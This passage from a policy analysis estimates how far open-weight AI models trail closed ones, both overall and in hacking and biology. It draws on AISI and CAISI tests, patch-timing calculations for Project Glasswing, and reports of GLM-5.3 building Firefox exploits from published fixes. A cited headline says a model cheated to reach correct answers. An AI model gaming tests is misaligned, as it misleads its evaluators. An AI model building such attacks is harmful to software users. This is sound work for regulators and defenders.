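The eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 can be set aside because they reflect one company's release schedule. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored within half a point of GPT-5.5 seven weeks earlier. Closed models took 6.9 months to get from GPT-5 to that level, which matches the usual pace.

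Under the strict rule, which requires the open model to score higher, the average lag was six months. The difference between six and seven months is within the error of the figures. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and at a pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 7 points corresponds to six months. That pace is an average over nearly two years, and closed models may have improved a little faster or slower in the months relevant to this estimate.

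The remaining two months come from Epoch's lenient 5% rule for ties. Two months of progress is 2.3 points, so on average the rule allowed a shortfall of about that size. On 1 May 2026 the best open model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points on the scores at the time. Closed models had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5 points, so the strict lag was 5.4 months. With an allowance of 2.3 points, Kimi K2.6 counts as equal to Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag starts on 11 December, when OpenAI released the slightly better GPT-5.2 Pro. This shortens the lag to 4.6 months.

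If the margin were 2.6 points, Kimi K2.6 would count as equal to GPT-5.2 Pro as well. No closed model beat GPT-5.2 Pro until 5 February, so the lag would drop to 2.8 months. The extra 0.3 points would shorten the lag by nearly two months because closed models advance in jumps. Anyone who puts a margin into a legal test should try it on past releases first.

The four-month figure is an estimate of when an open model may plausibly have caught up, and the six-month figure of when it probably has. A regulator worried about missing an open equivalent should prefer the four-month figure. The six-month figure is better for estimating how long closed release kept a capability out of general reach.

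### What to expect after a designation begins

Past rates of improvement allow a rough forecast of the lag. Suppose a regulator designates a closed model on 1 October 2026, and the model scores 166.4, which is on the trend Epoch AI fitted to leading closed models. Kimi K3 scored nine points less in July. From R1 to Kimi K3, the best open-weight score rose by about 12 points a year. If that continued, an open-weight model would reach 166.4 in April 2027, between six and seven months after the designation. At 14 points a year, it would happen in March, after about five months.

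By then the designated model would no longer be the newest. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a leading model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. With a six-month lag, three closed successors would typically be on sale before an open model matched the original, so the regulator would have several designations running at once, each at a different stage.

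The forecast assumes that open and closed developers will keep working under the conditions of the past two years. Those conditions could change in either direction during a designation.

### Computing power

The UK AI Security Institute lists the computing power and data needed to train leading models, and open developers' access to that power, among the things that will decide the size of the gap. One would expect closed developers to pull away, since the big American companies have far more of both. Lambert had expected something like this too, and suggests a reason why it hasn't happened. Capability may rise with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If both sides work equally well, then

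gap = β × log₁₀(F_closed / F_open)

where F is each side's compute and β is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. If closed developers use ten times as much, the gap is β points. It remains β points when both sides multiply their budgets by a hundred, since the ratio is unchanged. For the gap to double, the closed side would need a hundred times as much compute as the open side.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that open developers have so far needed relatively little training compute. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one-eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5, and scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Grok 4, a closed model from xAI, used some 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. The figures for the two closed models are speculative, but even if they were two or three times too high, both models would still have used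 far more compute than Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year before Kimi K2.5. The best open score rose by 8.5 points in that year with less than 50% more compute, so most of the gain must have come from better methods and data.

This makes it less likely that a chip shortage will suddenly change the lag, though it doesn't rule that out. These estimates may not fully count the computing power developers need for experiments and for generating training data. If the next advance depends on sheer scale, a limit on chips that has mattered little so far could matter a great deal.

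The same estimates put Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-5 well above it. This is a problem for rules based on compute, because a regulator who watched only for open models above the threshold could miss an open equivalent of GPT-5.

### Distillation and training tasks

Distillation lets open developers learn from closed models through the API, without access to the weights. A developer sends the closed model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers contain some of what the closed developer paid to discover, such as how to break a hard problem into manageable steps, and the open developer pays only for API use.

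Closed release therefore helps shorten the lag that its own value depends on. Competitors learn very little from a closed model that no outsider can query, but once the developer sells access to everyone, any competitor who can get an account can collect the model's answers. If open developers would need eight months to match the model unaided, and its answers save them two months, general release has cut the period in which closed release protects most by a quarter.

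How much time distillation saves is uncertain. In February 2026, Lambert thought that much of the catching up probably came from open developers constantly distilling the strongest commercial models. He expected distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning spreads. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and the model learns from its own successes, so it depends less on a stronger teacher model.

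Two months later, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) put more weight on the tasks used in training. He argues that people who explain Chinese progress mainly by distillation overlook the market for training environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises and gets its work checked. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies close behind them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. On this account, part of the lag is the time it takes for the price of these environments to fall, and blocking distillation would not stop companies from buying them.

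These are one informed observer's judgements. A direct test would compare how long open developers take to match closed models on general sale and closed models that only a few partners can use. If distillation matters a great deal, the second group should take noticeably longer to match. This would be hard to test well, because developers tend to restrict access to their strongest models, which would take longer to match anyway.

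Even without a measurement, the mechanism is a reason for a regulator not to give every closed release the same credit under a reduced designation. An API open to every paying customer lets competitors train their models on its answers, while access limited to vetted partners mostly doesn't. To prevent misuse, Toh and Jain recommend limiting how many requests each customer can make, and such limits also slow the collection of answers.

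Training data could also make the lag longer. Lambert expects open models to struggle as closed developers move from coding into law, accounting and healthcare. Much of the useful data in those fields is private, whereas programmers have put vast amounts of code online for anyone to train on. If he is right, an index made up largely of coding and mathematics could show a steady lag of six months while open models fall further behind in other professional work.

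### Decisions to publish or hold back

The lag also depends on whether the developers of strong models choose to publish the weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 with open weights and for a time had the best open model. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. In the index's May scores, Muse Spark had 155.1 points and Kimi K2.6 had 151.6. On those scores, the lag on 20 April would have been about two and a half months instead of five if Meta had published the weights. In the revised September scores, Muse Spark has only 152.6 points, and the lag would have been five months either way. Meta's decision clearly kept a stronger model from being openly available, but its effect on the lag depends on which scores are used.

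Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and keeps others closed. At the end of March 2026, its API-only Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, slightly more than Kimi K2.5. Closed models from companies that often publish weights make the lag especially uncertain for a regulator. Their developers could release the weights on any day, and the lag would fall at once, without the months of training that normally give some warning.

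Delays before release also affect the measured lag. Z.ai's two-week hold on the weights of GLM-5.3 lengthened it only slightly. Closed developers often wait much longer, which shortens it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days to release Claude Fable 5. Every extra month of testing before a closed release takes a month off the lag measured from that release, even if open developers work no faster. A country that made closed developers test for longer could therefore see the lag shrink and wrongly conclude that open models were catching up.

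Only a few companies make the leading open models. By Lambert's account, every open model that drew serious attention in the year to February 2026 came from China. The 17-benchmark analysis likewise gives nearly the same results for the period since July 2024 when it leaves out non-Chinese open models. The lag could grow considerably if Beijing changed its policy, or if three or four companies decided they could no longer afford to give their best models away. If just one company withdrew, the lag would probably grow much less, because the Chinese developers build on each other's published work and another could soon take its place.

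## Estimating the lag in dangerous capabilities

The general estimates are weak evidence for a regulator worried about one particular harm, such as attacks on computer networks or help with making a biological weapon, because open models' lag in a dangerous skill can be larger or smaller than their overall lag.

### Why a general index can mislead

Testers have estimated at least four different lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, it trailed closed models by 2.2 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put it about eight months behind on its own set of benchmarks (CAISI 2026). AISI found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks and at least seven on a simulated attack on a company's network. A regulator who used the index to judge hacking ability would have greatly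 underestimated the lag.

A model can lead on a broad index and still be ordinary at hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking set a record for open models on the ECI in November 2025. CAISI also rated it the most capable Chinese model of the time, but found it only modestly better than the older DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had the best general score of any model when Google released it that month. Yet Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists its score as zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack exercises from the testing company Irregular. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 29%. An open model that equals Gemini 3 Pro on a general index may therefore be useless for such attacks.

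The lag in overall capability can also overstate the lag in dangerous capabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) equates GLM-5.2's overall capability with that of GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, but equates its hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Anyone who used the overall lag to estimate the hacking lag would have counted on two more months of protection than they had.

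### Short hacking tasks and a simulated network

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the expertise a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

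GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty, although eight expert tasks are too few to detect anything but a large difference. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

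For the second part, AISI used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for hacking even at release. V4-Pro's lag is therefore at least seven months, and could be more if a stronger closed model had passed the point V4-Pro reached before then. AISI says its other simulated networks gave broadly similar results.

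Both parts suggest that open models have been catching up at hacking. AISI's internal tests had found open models released between January and September 2025 to be six to ten months behind closed ones. The general lag did not fall similarly over the same period.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so a user might pay more or less. At these prices, one Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs of V4-Pro. Extra runs help a model that sometimes succeeds but do little for one that gets stuck at the same place every time.

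AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The true lag could be a little shorter. The simulated networks have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. AISI also warns against using the result to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the much stronger closed models of April 2026. GLM-5.2 had matched only closed models that came before that jump in capability.

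### Why long attacks take longer to match

One might expect small weaknesses to add up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, whatever happened before. Its probability of completing all n steps is

P = pⁿ

A model with a 98% chance of completing each step has a 52% chance of finishing a 32-step attack. For a model with a 95% chance per step, the figure is 19%, so a gap of three percentage points on each step becomes a gap of 33 points on the whole attack.

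This explains a wider gap in scores on long tasks, but not a longer lag. If open models reach p = 0.98 four months after closed ones, they also reach 52% on the whole attack four months after closed ones. The lag gets longer only if an open model that matches an older closed model on short tasks is still worse at something long tasks require.

AISI could not tell from the runs why a model falls behind. It may lack the skill for one particular step, or it may be bad at making a plan and keeping to it over a long period. GLM-5.2's runs look more like a missing skill. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. A model with poor planning would probably have fallen behind more gradually. When the steps come in a fixed order, one missing skill blocks everything after it, whereas on 70 separate tasks it makes a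 model fail only the tasks that use that skill.

Training may also contribute. In reinforcement learning, a model usually has to finish an attempt before it gets a result to learn from, so each result takes much more computing power on long tasks. Developers with less computing power may concentrate on short tasks, which would leave their models weaker on long ones.

Other evidence points the same way. AISI's 2025 trends report also found a longer lag on METR's time horizons, which depend on long tasks, than on a general index. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested the model on short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended searches for new flaws, and found it strongest on the short tasks.

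The size of the difference is much less certain. Four months and seven months are the ages of two successive Claude Opus models, and the estimates differ only because GLM-5.2 performed like one of them on short tasks and like the other on the network. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

### Other measurements of the lag in hacking

CAISI also estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2, using the formula behind the ECI but without a separate slope for each benchmark. It fits the formula once to hacking tasks and once to tasks of all kinds, then reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. For example, 400 more points would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to 91%.

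GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models despite a lag of only four months. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The gap was this wide because closed models had improved so quickly that spring. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If open developers had stayed four months behind the old trend, they would have needed about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, until March 2027. On this estimate, a regulator who designated Mythos Preview in April and expected an open equivalent after four months would have expected it about seven months too early.

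CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters off, to see the most they could do, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack. So for someone who can't get past a closed developer's filters, GLM-5.2 may have been the first model of its strength that would help build an attack.

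Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points on this benchmark means little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29.

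The two institutes did not convert this into months, and they call the results preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the tests they could run. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, had already beaten 32% on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 was more than three months behind on that benchmark.

Kimi K3 also finished the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, whereas the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be 65%. That would make Kimi K3 a more serious threat than you would expect from its average, at least against a network where failed attempts go unnoticed. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

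Kimi K3 was much closer to the leaders in general capability, at 4.4 months behind on the ECI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain plenty of programming and very little hacking. This explanation is conjecture and rests on a disputed allegation. If it is right, a closed developer's filters stop misuse by customers and also slow the spread of the dangerous skill to other models. They can't stop a competitor from training for that skill directly.

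Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. In October, Epoch AI ranked it the best open model on the Cyber ECI, six to seven months behind closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a shorter lag of around four months, estimated by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI. Counting back from the end of August, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of February by Epoch AI's estimate and those of late April by the institute's. The jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came between those dates, so an open model has caught up with that jump by the institute's estimate but not by Epoch AI's.

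The lag may depend on the task. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's own tests GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56. It was clearly weaker on longer tasks, completing three of 13 CyScenarioBench attacks at least once. That was a record for an open model, but according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) notes that Irregular had first seen closed models make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2. That model came out in December 2025, which would suggest a lag of about eight months on long attacks, though Irregular did not say that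 the two models were equal.

Open models may hardly trail closed ones at finding software flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well AI systems find one common kind of flaw in web software. The scoring penalised both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

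Nobody can yet measure this lag properly. Epoch AI knows of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still have clear room to improve, and its June version of the Cyber ECI mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws. Memorization also makes the lag hard to measure. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 used memorized code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can detect the change without being very good at finding flaws in unfamiliar code. Irregular has found closed models doing this too, so it is unclear whether open or closed models benefit more from memorization.

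### Biology and chemistry

Far less is known about the lag in biology, and less still about chemistry. AISI's July study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities. The biology section of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measures how often the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. GLM-5.2 answered more often and more fully than the American models, which is evidence of weaker safeguards but not of greater capability, because a model that gave long, confident, wrong answers would have got the same result.

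CAISI's general science tests do check answers, but the leading models' scores are too close together to be useful. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Opus 4.8 got 90.9% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, with errors of about two points on each. A regulator could read these scores as showing that there is no lag, or only that the questions have become too easy. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work they could not otherwise do, which is the fear behind the rules.

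The closest thing to an estimate is third-hand. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* repeats a TechCrunch report that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. That is too vague to put in a rule, and it groups biology with hacking, although the lag in hacking is better known.

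The evidence is better on what the strongest models can do. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that these models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. To estimate a lag from these results, someone would have to give open-weight models the same tests and find when one first did as well.

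Developers' own tests don't provide enough data to estimate the lag. Each company mainly tests its own models, with exercises that others can't easily repeat, and some leave out whole subjects. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic prioritized biology when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, using long virology tasks written with the specialist group SecureBio, and did not evaluate chemical risk. Without a chemistry score for the closed model, researchers can't use an open model's score to estimate the lag.

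The lag in biology and chemistry could easily differ from the figure for hacking. A program can check within seconds whether an attack on software worked, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. Checking a laboratory procedure takes people, materials and often weeks, so open developers may be slower to match a closed model that has learned from such work. But much of biology is in published papers that every developer can use, and open models might be only weeks behind on tasks that depend mostly on reading. A regulator whose designation rests on biological or chemical risk should therefore treat the lag as unknown and not grant a reduction on the assumption that it is six months.

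The confidence ratings in the table below depend on how many tasks each result is based on, how directly the evaluator compared the models, and how much of the method is public.

| Domain | Open-weight model | Lag | Evaluator | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 2025 models | Several | 6 to 10 months | AISI, internal tests | Moderate |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI | Fairly high |
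| Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI | Fairly high |
| Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI | Moderate |
| Hacking, long attacks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 7 months | AISI | Moderate |
| Hacking, combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI | Moderate |
| Hacking, building attacks | Kimi K3 | More than 3 months | Calculated from scores by UK AISI and CAISI | Low |
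| Hacking, combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI | Moderate |
| Hacking, combined | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported by The Straits Times | Low |
| Finding software flaws | GLM-5.2 | Possibly close to zero | Semgrep, reported by eWeek | Low |
| Biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | Very low |
| Chemistry | None | No reliable estimate | None | None |

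## Working out what closed release protects before an open equivalent arrives

Until an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's developer decides who can use the capability, and others have time to prepare for its open release. How much they can do depends on when they first get access to the closed model and how fast they can repair the weaknesses they find with it. Some weaknesses take far longer to repair than the longest lag yet measured between closed and open models.

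### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the models. She agrees that such models could help people hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, but doubts that anyone can keep them scarce for long.

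Toner's reason is that the first developer to reach a capability spends enormous sums on it, but others can soon reproduce it for much less. She says it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. A government can follow the world's strongest models by watching a few large clusters, but if it wants to deny people a fixed capability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, it has more people and machines to watch every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough and inspectors had to watch every landowner. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even real nuclear controls, which have a scarce material to track, required a treaty, an international inspectorate,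 decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

Toner would therefore use the delay instead of trying to make it permanent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as developers multiply and also blocks good uses. In Toner's version, the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, and ends when attackers can do it. Developers can lengthen it by holding back open equivalents for a while, which she supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability sooner, even before any model has it. In 2025 Toner thought a buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests suggested it had.

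She doesn't promise the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive together, or operators of critical infrastructure could find the necessary changes too hard. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release.

Others argue that defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one, so staying ahead matters more than preparing. Toner partly accepts this. A newer model can find a flaw and write the repair, but somebody still has to check the repair and install it on millions of machines.

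A reduced designation would also create an incentive problem, because it would reward the closed developer for the delay while software companies, volunteers and governments do the work of preparing. A developer that kept its weights private for ten months and never let defenders use the model could claim the same credit as one that gave them access on the first day.

### Usable time

Only part of the lag is of use to a defender. For one group of defenders, the usable time is

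U = L − a − r

where L is the lag, a is the delay before the group gets access to the closed model, and r is the time it needs to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. If U is positive, the group finishes with that many days to spare. If it is negative, the open equivalent arrives while some of the flaws are still there to attack.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview gives real values for most of these terms. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large technology companies and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

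GLM-5.3 is the obvious candidate for the open equivalent, although testers disagree about whether it fully matches Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the weights would follow two weeks later, which would be 28 August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the release to August, so any delay was at most three days. The lag was therefore about 143 days, or 4.7 months.

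Rough values for r come from Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Most partners had found hundreds of serious flaws after a month, so we can allow 30 days for finding them. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. These add up to 89 days.

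| Group | L | a | r | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners from 7 April | 143 | 0 | 89 | 54 |
| Organisations invited on 2 June | 143 | 56 | 89 | −2 |
| Defenders with no access until GLM-5.3 | 143 | 143 | 89 | −89 |

The first partners could have finished almost eight weeks early. The second group would have finished slightly too late, even with access on the day of the announcement. If Anthropic had given it access a month sooner, it would have had four weeks to spare. The last row is a worst case, because defenders without Mythos Preview could still use weaker models on general sale and install their suppliers' patches.

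AISI puts the recent lag in hacking at four to seven months. At four months, the first partners would have finished 33 days before an open equivalent arrived, and the second group 23 days after. At seven months, both groups would have finished more than two months early. If the lag were under three months, even a partner with access from the first day would have had no time to spare.

The two-week average for writing a patch is probably too short. Such an average can normally include only flaws already patched, and by 22 May most of those reported to open-source projects were still unpatched. The same censoring problem affects estimates of the lag. If the true average were 60 days, the first partners' margin would shrink from 54 days to eight.

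The other terms can also vary. Anthropic had been scanning open-source software with Mythos Preview before announcing the model, so some projects had a head start. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had reached the model through an outside vendor. Anthropic said it was investigating, and the group reportedly wanted only to play with new models. For anyone who gets in that way, the lag is close to zero. Defenders can also lose access partway through, as Anthropic's customers did in June when a US export directive led the company to switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

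### What the partners repaired

Anthropic reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, but it reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla had found fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

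Some of the flaws Mozilla found are hard to catch by other means. Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox, a restricted process that keeps the site's code away from the rest of the computer. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes several flaws that would let an attacker out of the sandbox, though the attacker would still need a separate flaw to take control of the process inside it. Mozilla says that fuzzing, the usual method of feeding a program random input until it breaks, rarely finds sandbox escapes.

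Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

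Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies that own their code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software. A company with paid engineers can do far more than a volunteer project in the same months of closed release.

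In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, called the data fishy and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without the details. Timing partly explains the low patch count, since 22 May was only day 45 of the 143 and the industry allows 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Anthropic also says it misses patches that projects release without an announcement. But Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check most of the figures.

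Epoch AI looked for independent evidence of Mythos Preview's effect and found that, across 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI doesn't attribute all of the increase to the model, because Anthropic was also giving the partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on its code, which had been heavily audited and already searched by other AI tools, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

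Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview was a leap in writing exploits (code that turns a known flaw into a working attack) than in finding flaws. If the leap was mainly in writing exploits, defenders could have started much of the search for flaws without the model. The restriction then mainly gave them time to finish before attackers could easily turn flaws into attacks.

### Attacks built from published repairs

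Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix in the source code before the update reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The gap used to be fairly safe because few people had the skill to build an attack from a fix. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

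Four months later, researchers at Epoch AI showed that a downloadable model could do this too. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how they gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public up to the day that version came out. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then let it work without help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use and combine them. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

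GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Ament and colleagues put the computing cost at about $1,000 and note that Firefox has some 200 million users. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also reports that a similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 was spent.

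The six successes in six attempts weren't independent, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. iXBT reports that the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw each time and used it to escape the sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The model therefore needed more than the published fixes, and it may do worse against later versions. Either Mozilla's search in the spring missed this flaw, or newer code introduced it.

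Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 gave a similar result with more human help. Kumari reports that in one session with researchers, the model combined several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into an attack that could read a visitor's files. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. Building it took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

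The last stage of r, getting repairs installed, therefore becomes more dangerous for defenders once an open equivalent exists. A fix published on 1 May gave a useful hint only to skilled people and those with access to a strong closed model, but by September anyone with $1,000 might have been able to use it. Defenders who finish during the lag avoid most of that risk, while those who finish later need to get each fix installed much sooner after publishing it.

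### The October vulnerabilities

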